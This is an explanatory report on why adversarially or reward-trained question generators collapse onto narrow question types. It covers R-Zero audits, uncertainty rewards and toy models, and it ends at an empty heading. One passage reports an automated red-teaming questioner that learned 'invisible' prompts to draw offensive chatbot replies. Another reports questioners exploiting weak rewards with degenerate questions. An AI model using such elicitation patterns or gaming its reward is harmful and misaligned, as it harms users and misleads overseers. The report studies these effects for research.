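# The collapse of adversarially trained question generators onto narrow question types

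## How a questioner is trained against a solver

A questioner, also called a challenger, proposer or teacher, is a language model that writes questions and learns from a reward. Each question gets a score for how well it served its purpose, usually to find what another model cannot yet do reliably, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely. As training goes on, the questioner's output often concentrates on a few question types, which is called narrowing or collapse. Questions are of the same type if they ask for the same sort of thing ("in what year") or need the same solution.

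### Questions as a test of a text

Questions can be used to score an artifact, meaning a generated text such as a summary, a caption or a set of notes. A summary counts as good if someone who has read only the summary can answer questions about the source. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains an image captioner this way. A language model that cannot see the image uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. For example, if the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. The caption's reward is the share of sampled questions the model answers correctly. This avoids asking a model for an overall grade, which captioners learn to inflate by writing captions that are too long or too short for the image.

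Systems differ in how they decide whether a text answers a question. *LongSumEval* (2026) requires the reader to answer from what the summary explicitly states or return "unanswerable". *CaptionQA* (2025) adds an option for questions the caption cannot settle, which distinguishes captions that omit the answer from captions that are wrong. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) is more lenient and counts a question as answered if a reader can work out the answer from the summary. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to running notes. They trained a model to keep notes of limited length while reading a scientific paper piece by piece, so that a second model with fixed weights could answer questions at the end. Information left out of the notes is lost unless the paper repeats it.

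The usual practice is to write the questions once, before training begins. In CapRL, a large vision model drafts questions for each image, and a filter keeps only those that a smaller model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026), which trains an audio captioner, prepares 20 to 30 questions per reference caption in the same way. With a fixed list, the artifact writer earns nothing for content the questions don't cover, and if length is limited, including that content reduces its reward. The writer can learn to omit such content from the rewards alone, without seeing the questions.

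Some indirect evidence supports this worry. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a captioner for charts of time series on questions written in advance. Only 28% of the drafted questions passed a check against the raw numbers, and most of those asked which interval held a high or a low. In the case study, the trained captioner's caption named 21 positions in time but gave no values. When a reader had to pick out the right series from the caption, the captioner's score on one benchmark fell from 0.550 before training to 0.448 after. Zhang and colleagues blame the model that wrote the questions, because current models understand time series poorly. The list was both fixed and bad, so the result doesn't show how much harm a fixed list of good questions would do.

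The natural response is to keep changing the questioner, so that once the summary covers what the old questions asked, new ones can target what is still missing. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this. One set of models drafts a summary, another drafts a 30-question quiz, and an examinee answers the quiz using only the summary. Both texts are revised until the reviewers and the examinee find no problems or the iterations run out. But the models are only prompted, and no reward changes their weights, so the system offers no evidence on what reward training does to a questioner. *ACE-Cap* (2026) comes closer, because its questioner and answerer both change during training. The questioner inspects a draft caption of a recording and asks questions, which the answerer replies to with access to the recording. However, these questions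 gather material for the final caption rather than look for faults in a finished one.

In most of the systems whose questioners researchers have measured, the questioner poses problems, mostly in mathematics, to a solver, which is a model that tries to answer from its own ability and usually also trains on the questions. There is much less evidence on questioners that test an artifact, such as a summary, and the findings from solver systems may not fully apply to them. A questioner that tests a summary has to stay within the source document, whereas a mathematical questioner can invent any problem.

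### One round of training

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It makes two copies of a single base model, one to ask questions and one to answer them, and uses no outside questions or answers. Each training round trains the questioner and then the solver.

The questioner receives the same prompt every time. It asks for a new competition-style problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The solver, whose weights stay fixed during this phase, answers each question ten times, and because a language model samples its output the answers can differ. Let s be the share of answers in the largest agreeing group. If seven of the ten answers are 42, then s is 0.7. The reward for the question is

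min(s, 1 − s),

which peaks at 0.5 when half of the answers agree and falls to zero when all of them do. This is the uncertainty reward, in the notation of a follow-up paper by Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*. Huang and colleagues print it as 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is exactly twice as large. A badly formatted question earns nothing, and a repetition penalty takes something off for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

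The system turns these scores into different behaviour through policy-gradient training, which samples some outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the better outputs become more probable and the worse ones less. R-Zero uses a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others drawn from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. R-Zero draws questions in groups of four. If four questions have s equal to 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, their rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the mean is 0.25, so the update makes the first two questions more probable and the last two less. Doubling every reward would change almost nothing here, because the division cancels the factor of two. The factor does matter when a penalty is subtracted from the reward, because the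 same penalty is then half as large relative to the reward.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move, partly through a KL penalty. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. In R-Zero's printed formula, the reference is the previous version of the model being trained, so the penalty restrains each step more than the total change over training.

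Why aim for half? Huang and colleagues appeal to a result about how much the solver has left to learn from a question. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the KL divergence between its current behaviour and the best attainable behaviour is at least

p(1 − p) / 2β²,

where β is a constant of the training set-up. The numerator is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when success is certain. This is a reasonable motivation and something short of a proof. A lower bound guarantees that evenly split questions leave room to learn, but it doesn't rule out that other questions leave as much. And p here is the chance of earning the reward, which in R-Zero means agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

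The solver trains next. The questioner, now fixed, writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A filter keeps only questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the majority answer. That majority answer becomes the label, and the solver trains with GRPO on a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

The filter removes questions on which all of the solver's answers agree, because every answer then gets the same reward, none differs from the group mean, and the question contributes nothing to the update. It also removes questions with widely scattered answers, which often mean that the question is ambiguous or the label is unreliable. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the solver's average fell by 0.7 points on mathematics benchmarks and by about six points on general reasoning.

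The improved solver is then held fixed while the questioner trains against it again, so a question that used to make the solver's answers disagree may now receive no reward. The phases are short, with five update steps for the questioner and fifteen for the solver.

The loop has no answer key, so the majority labels may be wrong. In the first round, 79% of them matched reference answers from GPT-4o, and a separate check with Gemini put the figure at 71%. Both figures fell in later rounds. The solver still improved for a while. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 49.07 in three rounds, then fell to 46.52 in the fourth. Training the questioner accounts for a good part of the early gain, since questions from an untrained questioner raised the average only to 44.36, compared with 48.06 after one full round. Keeping two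 separate models also helps. When a single set of weights served as both questioner and solver, the average peaked at 47.31 in the first round and then declined.

Researchers use entropy and embeddings to examine what a questioner has learned to write. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible outputs. It is zero for a model that always writes the same question and highest for one that is equally likely to write any question. An embedding represents a text as a vector, or list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

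### When the questioner gets paid

R-Zero rewards its questioner for questions that leave the solver uncertain. Other rewards are possible, and the choice affects which questions the questioner is trained to write.

A questioner can receive a reward when the solver fails. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule in asymmetric self-play, an earlier robotics method in which one agent sets tasks and another attempts them. It is the only one of these rules that is strictly adversarial, meaning that one side gains exactly when the other loses. It requires an independent way to tell that the solver has failed, such as the state of the world for a robot's task or the source document for a summary. Mathematics without an answer key has no such check. The questioner could supply its own solution, but both models usually start from the same weights,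 so there is no reason to trust its solution over the solver's. The rule also rewards impossible questions as much as hard ones.

Rewarding the questioner when the solver succeeds has the opposite weakness. On its own, this reward favours questions that any model can answer, so it makes sense only with a second condition, such as that the solver fails without the summary. CapRL's question filter combines conditions in this way, but Xing and colleagues apply it once, to questions from a model that they do not train. In their system, the reward for correct answers goes to the caption writer.

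The uncertainty reward falls between these two. It measures only agreement among the solver's own answers, so it requires no answer key. It also makes the training less adversarial, because the questioner gets little reward for defeating the solver so completely that all ten answers differ. It can still reward bad questions, since an ambiguous problem with two natural readings can split the answers evenly.

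Chen and colleagues use a coarser form of it for arithmetic and algebra. Their questioner earns 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 if the answers are all the same or all different. For programming problems, the questioner also writes unit tests and is rewarded when the solver's program passes some but not all of them. The two versions compare as follows with ten sampled answers.

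| Answers in the largest agreeing group | Reward min(s, 1 − s), as in Li and colleagues | Reward in Chen and colleagues | Kept for solver training by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0 | no |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 1 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 1 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 1 | no |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | no |

The graded reward keeps pushing the questioner towards an even split, while the flat reward is the same for all questions that produce any partial agreement. Questions can still get harder under the flat reward. In the arithmetic samples that Chen and colleagues print, the questioner starts with 563 + 247 − 189 and after twenty training steps writes 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

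## What narrowed questioners ask

### Questions about a passage

*Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019) describes an early example of a questioner going wrong under reward. Hosking and Riedel trained a small neural network to write reading-comprehension questions, given a passage and the position of the answer in it. The network first learned to imitate questions written by people, and was then tuned with policy-gradient training on several rewards. One reward was the score of a separate question-answering model that tried to find the answer using the passage and the new question. This made the training cooperative rather than adversarial, since the questioner earned more when the other model succeeded. Another reward was the probability of the question's wording under a language model, used as a stand-in for fluency.

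One passage traces Methodist beliefs to the writings of "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)" and a few others. The two names are the answer, and the human-written question asks for two founders of the United Methodist Church. After tuning on the question-answering reward alone, the network wrote "who in anglicans ?". This is barely a question, but "anglicans" is right beside the names in the passage, and the reward only requires that the question lead the answering model to the answer. Across the test set, this tuning raised the answering model's score by 3.9 points, but it also raised the questions' perplexity by 226, meaning their wording became less probable. Tuning on the fluency reward alone instead made the network repeat a phrase about the writings of the church's founders over and over.

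Hosking and Riedel also asked three people to rate 300 generated questions from 1 to 5. Tuning the network on both rewards together improved both automatic scores, but its average human rating fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Questions written by people scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance. The correlation between the answering model's score and human ratings of relevance was 0.439. A low score from the model was a fairly good sign of a terrible question, but a high score didn't separate decent questions from good ones.

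This is good evidence that a questioner will exploit a weak reward, but only weak evidence about narrowing. The answer was supplied with the passage, so the reward could change how the network asked its questions but not the mix of dates, names and reasons it asked about. Hosking and Riedel also give an example of the "who in ..." form but do not count how often it occurred.

If a questioner does choose its own answers, it probably starts out favouring names and numbers, as question sets written by people do. For *SQuAD* (2016), the usual training data for question-writing models at the time, crowdworkers read a paragraph, asked up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. *PQuAD* (2022), a Persian set, sorts its answers in a similar way. The figure for dates in SQuAD comes from *Question Answering in Natural Language* (2023).

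| Type of answer | SQuAD | PQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9% | 10.2% |
| Other number | 10.9% | 13.4% |
| Person | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Place | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 27.0% |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Dates, numbers, people and places make up about 37% of the answers in SQuAD and about half in PQuAD. Questions about how or why something happened are much rarer. In *JaQuAD* (2022), a Japanese set, 19.7% of answers are dates or times, while 1.0% are causes and 0.5% are ways of doing something. This is partly because each answer must be a stretch of the passage, which suits dates better than explanations. A modern language model given an open-ended instruction to write questions won't necessarily start from the same mix.

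Nobody seems to have measured whether a reward would push such a questioner further towards dates and numbers if its target were a summary. No published system appears to train a questioner by reward against a summariser, a captioner or a note-writer and report which types of question it writes, though there may be an exception in a field this young. In the nearest systems, the designers set the mix of question types by hand. The quizzes in the summarising system by Wang and colleagues always contain ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions. The prompt in *Closing the Verification Loop* spreads its questions over seven levels of audio analysis. Xing and colleagues ask for five challenging questions about the object in an image, and their sample question is about the colour of a kayak.

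*Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) used reinforcement learning to train the summariser, and took its questions from human-written summaries. *VisPlay* (2025) is closer because it trains a questioner, using images, an uncertainty reward and a diversity term. But the answering model is given the image itself, so there is no caption whose gaps the questioner could learn to find. The idea that a questioner trained against summaries would settle on dates and figures is therefore a reasonable guess, based on questioners that did a different task.

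### Questions that provoke a bad reply

One of those is a questioner built to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) Before any training for the task, the questioner wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded questions that drew such replies. This reward is strictly adversarial, unlike the uncertainty reward in R-Zero.

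The adversarially trained question generator worked better than the other methods in the comparison, especially when the KL penalty was low. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". They followed the pattern "If you were invisible, what would you do?", which is inoffensive but evidently leads to bad answers.

Counting a word is a crude way to measure question types, since two questions about invisibility could differ in other respects. Still, the word is so rare in ordinary questions that a share of 78% is hard to explain except by a single successful pattern. Questions also lost some variety without reinforcement learning, though less. A questioner trained with supervised learning drew offensive replies about as often as one that had successful questions as examples in its prompt, but its questions were less diverse.

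People who write questions to defeat a model seem to keep more variety, at least in their subjects. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited trivia enthusiasts to write for Quizbowl, a quiz contest in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier. An interface showed the writers a question-answering model's guesses and the words that led to them, and the writers revised their clues until the model answered wrongly or they gave up. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In a random sample of 100 questions, history was the largest of six subject areas, with 22%, and the smallest, which covered religion, mythology, philosophy and social science, had 13%.

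A neural model that the questions did not target was 32.4% accurate on the first batch, compared with 54.1% on ordinary questions. Human players found the questions no harder than usual.

But the comparison with a trained questioner is loose. A group of 115 people with different interests will vary more than a single network, and no training update made each writer more likely to repeat what had worked. Subject is also a poor guide to question type. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a writer preparing a question about Brahms replaces a person's name with a description of his job and gives a piece's title in German. Both tricks would work in most subjects, so a set of questions can cover all six areas and still rely on a few tricks.

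### Three audits of R-Zero

The most detailed measurements concern R-Zero, the mathematical self-play system described above. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) all examined the questions that R-Zero's questioner writes after training. They differ on what makes two questions the same, which affects how to read their numbers.

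| Audit | Two questions are alike if they ... | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | fall in the same one of 128 topic clusters | share of questions in the ten largest clusters | 61.2% (untrained model) | 79.5% (trained questioner) |
| Li, He and colleagues | need the same technique, or have the same structure or concept | share that repeats a question from an earlier round | 71% | 84% |
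| Li, Huang and colleagues | have the same mathematical set-up and ask for the same thing | share of questions in the five largest groups | 17.0% (round 1) | 69.0% (round 5) |

Each paper also proposes a fix, which gave its team some reason to want R-Zero to look bad. This potential bias is least worrying in the third paper, because Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang worked on both it and R-Zero, and its experiments ran the code that the R-Zero team had released. All three audits used small Qwen3 base models, and it is unknown how far the figures apply to larger models or other model families.

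#### Topic clusters

Mishra first used a clustering algorithm to divide about 12,500 competition problems from MATH, a well-known training set, into 128 groups based on their embeddings. Many of the groups match a familiar topic, such as probability or a branch of geometry. Mishra then assigned every generated question to the group whose centre was nearest.

The untrained model's questions landed in 89 of the 128 clusters. After R-Zero's training, the questioner's questions landed in 65. The spread within those clusters also became more unequal. Mishra measures this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For k clusters, where cluster i holds xᵢ questions and the average cluster holds x̄, it is

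G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2k²x̄).

The sum adds up the differences in question counts between all pairs of clusters. For 100 questions in four clusters, G is 0 if each cluster holds 25, 0.45 if one holds 70 and the others 10 each, and 0.75 if one holds all 100. With 128 clusters, the maximum is about 0.99. G was 0.81 for the untrained model and 0.90 for the trained questioner.

The untrained model already used the clusters very unevenly, and training made this worse. The rise from 0.81 to 0.90 looks modest because these values are close to the top of the scale. Entropy, which gives a better sense of the change, fell from 4.96 to 3.71 bits, equivalent to going from about 31 equally used clusters to about 13.

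One cluster alone held 951 questions, nearly fifty times the average. This implies a total of around 2,500 questions, with nearly two fifths of them in that cluster. Mishra inspected it and found that it consisted almost entirely of problems about dividing one polynomial by another. Two of the printed examples, slightly shortened, are:

- Find the smallest positive integer n such that xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + ⋯ + x + 1 is divisible by x³ + x² + x + 1.
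- Find the smallest positive integer n such that xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + ⋯ + x + 1 is divisible by x⁴ + 1.

Multiplying by x − 1 solves both questions. It turns the long sum into xⁿ⁺¹ − 1 and x³ + x² + x + 1 into x⁴ − 1, so the first condition holds when n + 1 is a multiple of 4, and the smallest such n is 3. In the second question, x⁴ + 1 is a factor of x⁸ − 1 but not of xᵏ − 1 for any smaller positive k, so n is 7. A solver that has learned this step can answer any number of such questions with new divisors. Another printed example replaces the sum with xⁿ + 1 and the divisor with x² + x + 1, and no n works.

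The size of that cluster is the most striking number in the three audits, but it has limitations. Mishra rebuilt R-Zero rather than using its released code, and trained the questioner at a learning rate five times as high as in the other two papers, which may have exaggerated the narrowing. The comparison covers only an untrained and a trained questioner, so it can't show when the narrowing happened. Mishra's own method also uses the same map to reward variety, which is more of a problem for judging that method than for judging R-Zero. But a map drawn from one set of problems could miss differences between questions that the set doesn't cover.

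#### Repeats of earlier rounds

Li, He and colleagues measured how often a questioner repeats its questions from earlier rounds. A second model turned each question into a short program that solves it, with abstract names replacing specific objects such as apples or rabbits. For each new question, the researchers retrieved the three earlier questions with the most similar programs, and GPT-4o judged whether the new one duplicated any of them. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training.

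The judge's instructions define duplicates very broadly. Two questions count as duplicates if both need the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), so questions across much of elementary number theory would be duplicates of each other. GPT-4o is also instructed to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The 84% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of questions a person would call repeats.

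The rise in R-Zero's share of duplicates is more informative than the level, but the stock of earlier questions grows every round, so a new question is more likely to closely match one even if the questioner hasn't changed. The stock also grew for the questioner that Li, He and colleagues trained to avoid repetition, yet the same judge found that its duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. A growing stock doesn't necessarily raise the share of duplicates, so at least part of R-Zero's rise probably reflects a real change in its questions.

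The paper's examples show that repeated questions can differ only in their numbers. In one group, the task is to find the smallest n such that n is divisible by one number, n + 1 by a second and n + 2 by a third. The three numbers are 3, 4 and 5 in one version, 5, 7 and 11 in another, and 3, 5 and 7 in the last. The same method gives all three answers, which are 3, 20 and 54. In two other questions, the task is to count the ways to paint a row of houses so that no neighbours match, first with 10 houses and three colours and then with 20 houses and ten colours.

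Similar wording can also hide differences between questions. Li, He and colleagues print one number-theory question from each of five rounds to show how R-Zero's questions become harder. Four of them ask for the smallest positive integer n with some property. In round 1 the property concerns the number of divisors of n and n², while in round 3 it concerns the repeating digits of 1/n. These two questions need quite different mathematics, but a count of opening phrases would group them together, just as a count of shared words would separate the painted houses.

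Li, He and colleagues describe R-Zero's behaviour as mode cycling, which means moving from one narrow type of question to another and later returning to the first. Their numbers are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a questioner that stayed on a single type throughout would also produce a high share of repeats. Telling the two apart would require the share of each type in each round, and the paper reports only totals.

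Printed samples, including the polynomial ones above, are useful for seeing what a question type looks like but give little evidence of how common it is. Li, He and colleagues print three versions of a question asking how many arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS keep the vowels apart, as a clear case of repetition. Mishra prints almost the same question in a list of five meant to illustrate the variety of an improved questioner. Both can be right, because one such question is harmless, while hundreds would be a symptom of collapse.

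#### Types of task

The October 2026 audit by Li, Huang and colleagues uses the definition of question types closest to this report's. They randomly sampled 200 questions that R-Zero's questioner produced in its fifth round and that passed R-Zero's filter on solver agreement. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, then sorted them by type. Three types accounted for 119 of the 200 questions (59.5%), though random sampling variation alone could move that figure by about seven percentage points either way.

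Questions were sorted one at a time, and each either joined an existing group or started a new one with a short description of its set-up and task. Questions that differed only in numbers, notation or wording went in the same group, but sharing a topic or general technique was not enough. Two unrelated problems that both need modular arithmetic would therefore count as different here, whereas the judge in the *R-Diverse* audit would count them as duplicates. This makes it harder to attribute the high concentration to a loose definition.

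To follow the change over time, the team sampled 200 questions from the solver's training data in each of the first five rounds. They gave the sorting model only the text of the questions, not the round or the system's name. Because the order of the questions could affect the groups, the model sorted each sample three times in different random orders, and the team averaged the results. The five largest groups contained 17.0% of the questions in round 1 and 69.0% in round 5. Of the three audits, this one gives the best evidence that narrowing develops during training, because it applies the same procedure to equal-sized samples and the questions start out varied.

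That start is compatible with Mishra's finding that the untrained model's questions were very unevenly spread across topics, because one topic cluster can hold many types of task. A model can write most of its questions in a few areas of mathematics and still rarely set the same exercise twice. If both measurements are sound, R-Zero's questioner already concentrates on a few topics before training, and training narrows it to a few exercises.

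The questioner may not be the only cause of the concentration in these samples. They contain only the questions the solver trained on, not everything the questioner wrote. If questions of the favoured types split the solver's answers more reliably than other questions, they will pass the filter more often, and the training data will be narrower than the questioner's raw output. GPT-5.6-Sol also did all of the sorting, and the paper reports no comparison with human sorting.

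Li, Huang and colleagues also checked how R-Zero grouped questions of the largest type. R-Zero groups questions by BLEU, a score of how many word sequences two texts share, and it split that type into 22 clusters. In one published pair, both questions build the same sequence and ask for the same computation, but the wording and the numbering of the terms differ enough that R-Zero put them in separate clusters.

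## Why the reward favours one kind of question

### Short facts

Suppose a report contains 60 dates and figures and 5 causal claims, such as why a factory closed. Its one-page summary keeps 6 of the dates and figures and 4 of the causal claims. A questioner writes questions from the report without seeing the summary, and gets a reward of 1 when a reader of the summary cannot answer and 0 otherwise. If it asks about a random date or figure, the reader cannot answer 54 times in 60, so the average reward is 0.9. For a random causal claim, the reader cannot answer one time in five, so the average reward is 0.2. Training will therefore make questions about dates and figures more common.

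Most people would be happy with this summary, but the reward counts every missing fact equally. The writer could bring the failure rate for causes to zero by adding the fifth causal claim. Bringing the failure rate for dates and figures down to 20% would mean adding 42 more of them, which won't fit in a one-page summary. A short text has to leave out most of whatever the source has a lot of, so the generator keeps earning reward for questions about those things.

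A questioner with access to the summary would do equally well by asking about the missing causal claim, since that question would also fail every time. But the summary omits only one causal claim and 54 dates and figures, so if the questioner chose evenly among these omissions, 98% of its questions would still be about dates and figures.

The example works only if the questioner is rewarded when the reader fails. Under the uncertainty reward, a reader that replied "unanswerable" ten times out of ten would earn the questioner nothing, because its answers would all agree. A reader that guessed different years might produce a higher reward. The argument that the reward favours questions about dates is therefore strongest for a strictly adversarial questioner with a source document to check against. Researchers have measured this kind of questioner least.

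Dates and names are also easy to check. A program can compare "1987" with "1987", but two correct explanations of why a factory closed may have few words in common. A strict checker could therefore mark correct explanations as failures and reward the questioner for asking for them. To prevent this, designers usually keep only questions with one clear answer, which removes many questions that ask for explanations.

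People who write questions under such a rule produce many questions with short factual answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each writer looked at four answers to their question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to abandon the question if all four were right. The question also needed a single indisputable answer, so writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second person then answered the question independently, and it was kept only if the two answers matched.

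Dates made up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%. Together these categories account for 82%, compared with about 37% in SQuAD, whose writers weren't trying to defeat a model. The comparison is loose, since SQuAD's writers worked from a paragraph and SimpleQA's could ask about anything they could support with a web page. It also doesn't separate the effect of seeking hard questions from that of requiring one short answer. Both datasets were also written by people rather than by a question generator trained with reward.

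Templates probably add to the advantage. A questioner that has learned "In what year did X happen?" can reuse it for almost any event in almost any document. To ask why something happened, it has to work out which events the document connects.

### What the checker allows

A questioner can earn a reward only for questions that the rest of the system can score. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on simulated scenes of balls, walls and ramps. The model writes a program that describes a scene, a simulator runs the program, and the same model answers questions about a video of the result.

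In the baseline, the simulator ran each scene once, so it could produce questions about where an object would end up, how it had started out, or what its physical properties were. Over 100 training rounds, the baseline produced no questions about interventions or counterfactuals, such as where a ball would have landed without a particular wall. A single run can't answer that question, but the full system runs the scene again with the wall removed and compares the two outcomes, so it can generate such questions and score the answers.

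This limit is built into the system because the simulator writes the questions from templates and the model chooses only the scene. The baseline could not have asked a counterfactual question whatever its reward. In the full system, the model doesn't choose the type of question either. A program draws it from eight families, mostly favouring those that the solver gets right about half the time. Each family has a minimum weight, so those the solver has mastered don't disappear. PhysEvolve therefore shows how a checker can exclude a type of question, but it provides no evidence on which types a questioner would choose for itself.

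The missing questions seem to have affected what the model learned, though only on some tests. On 90 questions about which wall to remove so that a ball lands in a given pit, accuracy rose from 20.0% before training to 44.4% with the full system, but only to 21.1% when Hu and colleagues switched off the second simulation. On a benchmark of real videos, however, the single-run baseline scored 55.8% and the full system 54.5%. Each figure comes from one training run.

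The baseline also shows how bad questions can receive high rewards when the checker is lenient. The checker gave partial credit for answers close to the truth. When the solver had to predict where an object would go, it scored 0.373 on average without one exactly correct answer in 100 rounds. The measure of a question's usefulness was 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the solver's average score, which has the same shape as the uncertainty reward. A question with an average score of 0.373 gets 0.746 out of a possible 1, as if the solver were close to mastering it, whereas exact marking would give it zero.

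Mathematical self-play without an answer key has an even looser checker. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, suggest that this is why questioners settle on templates. In a game such as Go, the rules determine which positions are legal and who has won, so a position that keeps beating a good opponent has to be difficult. No rules certify that a mathematics question is difficult, so a questioner can earn its reward from any wording that makes the solver answer inconsistently, without any grasp of why. This hypothesis is plausible, but it only explains why simple templates can earn the reward, not why training would concentrate on one of them.

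### Why one type takes everything

In a toy example, a questioner can write five types of question, about dates, names, numbers, places and causes. Date questions earn an average reward of 0.5, and each of the other types earns 0.4. The solver stays fixed for now, and the questioner's only goal is to maximise its average reward, so it does best by writing only date questions.

If the questioner spreads its output evenly, it earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. More generally, if pᵢ is the share of type i and rᵢ is its average reward, the expected reward is

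J = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + ⋯ + p₅r₅.

This is linear in the shares. In the toy case it reduces to J = 0.4 + 0.1p, where p is the share of date questions. Each percentage point that moves to dates from another type adds 0.001. This gain doesn't shrink as p grows, so the maximum is at p = 1, where the questioner writes only date questions and J is 0.5, rather than at a mixture. A gap of 0.001 between dates and the other types would lead to the same result, though more slowly.

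Would training actually reach this maximum? Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised version of policy-gradient training with no sampling noise. Let aᵢ be the amount by which type i's reward exceeds the current average. They show that the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

With an even mix in the toy case, a is 0.08 for dates and −0.02 for every other type, so dates gain on each of them at a rate of 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.02. When dates reach 60% of the output and the other types have 10% each, the rate is 0.03. The reward for dates is now closer to the average, because dates make up most of the output, but their larger share more than offsets this. At 99% the rate falls to about 0.001. The shift towards dates is therefore fastest when their share is intermediate, and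 it becomes very slow near total collapse.

The share of each question type matters because the questioner learns only from questions it writes. If it writes ten times as many questions about dates as about causes, training has ten times as many chances to reinforce date questions.

The equation from Sinha and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that this makes collapse inevitable, even among outcomes with equal rewards. If all five types earned 0.4, every aᵢ would be zero and the shares would stay where they were. The shares of equally rewarded types do become unstable when another type earns less. If names also earned 0.5 and the questioner started with 30% dates, 10% names and 60% other types, dates and names would both gain share. Dates would gain faster because they started with more, and the gap would widen until the other types had nearly vanished. The final mix would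 then depend on the starting shares. Real training also has noise, which could shift the mix further.

Experiments show that a model can collapse onto one of several equally good options. Sinha and colleagues trained a small model to move around a grid with four equally rewarding regions, one in each corner. Training with GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

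Another small experiment suggests a different reason why training narrows a model's output. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simple text model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and gave every valid output the same reward. Across eight random starting models, training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6%, but average entropy fell to 0.23 and the outputs moved far from the varied distribution used as the target. A model of the same kind, kept as close as possible to that target, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. A limited model seems to have to give up variety to produce valid outputs reliably, and the reward depends only on validity.

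A larger model has more capacity, but the same pressure could apply to a questioner. Suppose that well-formed questions about dates and about causes both receive a reward of 0.4, but the questioner's date questions are well-formed 95% of the time and its cause questions only 70%. If malformed questions receive nothing, as in R-Zero, the average reward is 0.38 for dates and 0.28 for causes, which favours date questions even though the well-formed ones are no better than those about causes.

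Taken literally, the linear argument predicts that the single highest-reward question should displace all others, including those of its own type, which is more extreme than what the audits of R-Zero found. Several factors probably keep training from reaching that point. An update that makes one date question more probable also makes similar ones more probable, because the same weights produce all of them, so whole types tend to rise together. R-Zero's repetition penalty is larger for near-identical wording than for a shared method. Training also ends after a limited number of steps. In the summary example, each new document has its own names and years, so the exact question has to change while its type can stay the same.

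The argument also assumes that training maximises only the reward. Adding a KL penalty can make a mixture of question types optimal, because the penalty isn't linear in the shares. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty the best policy gives some probability to every action that the reference model might take, and it describes this as avoiding mode collapse. But that probability can be so small that a question type appears only once in ten thousand questions. How much variety survives depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gap in rewards, and the same proof shows that the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest reward as the penalty shrinks.

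*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) quantifies this for a strong form of the penalty, which grows without limit as the model abandons anything the reference model does. If the best strategy beats every other by a margin Δ, and the penalty has weight β, the combined share of all the other strategies is at most β/Δ times their share in the reference model. When the margin is fifty times the weight, the other strategies together make up at most 2% of the output.

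### When the solver catches up

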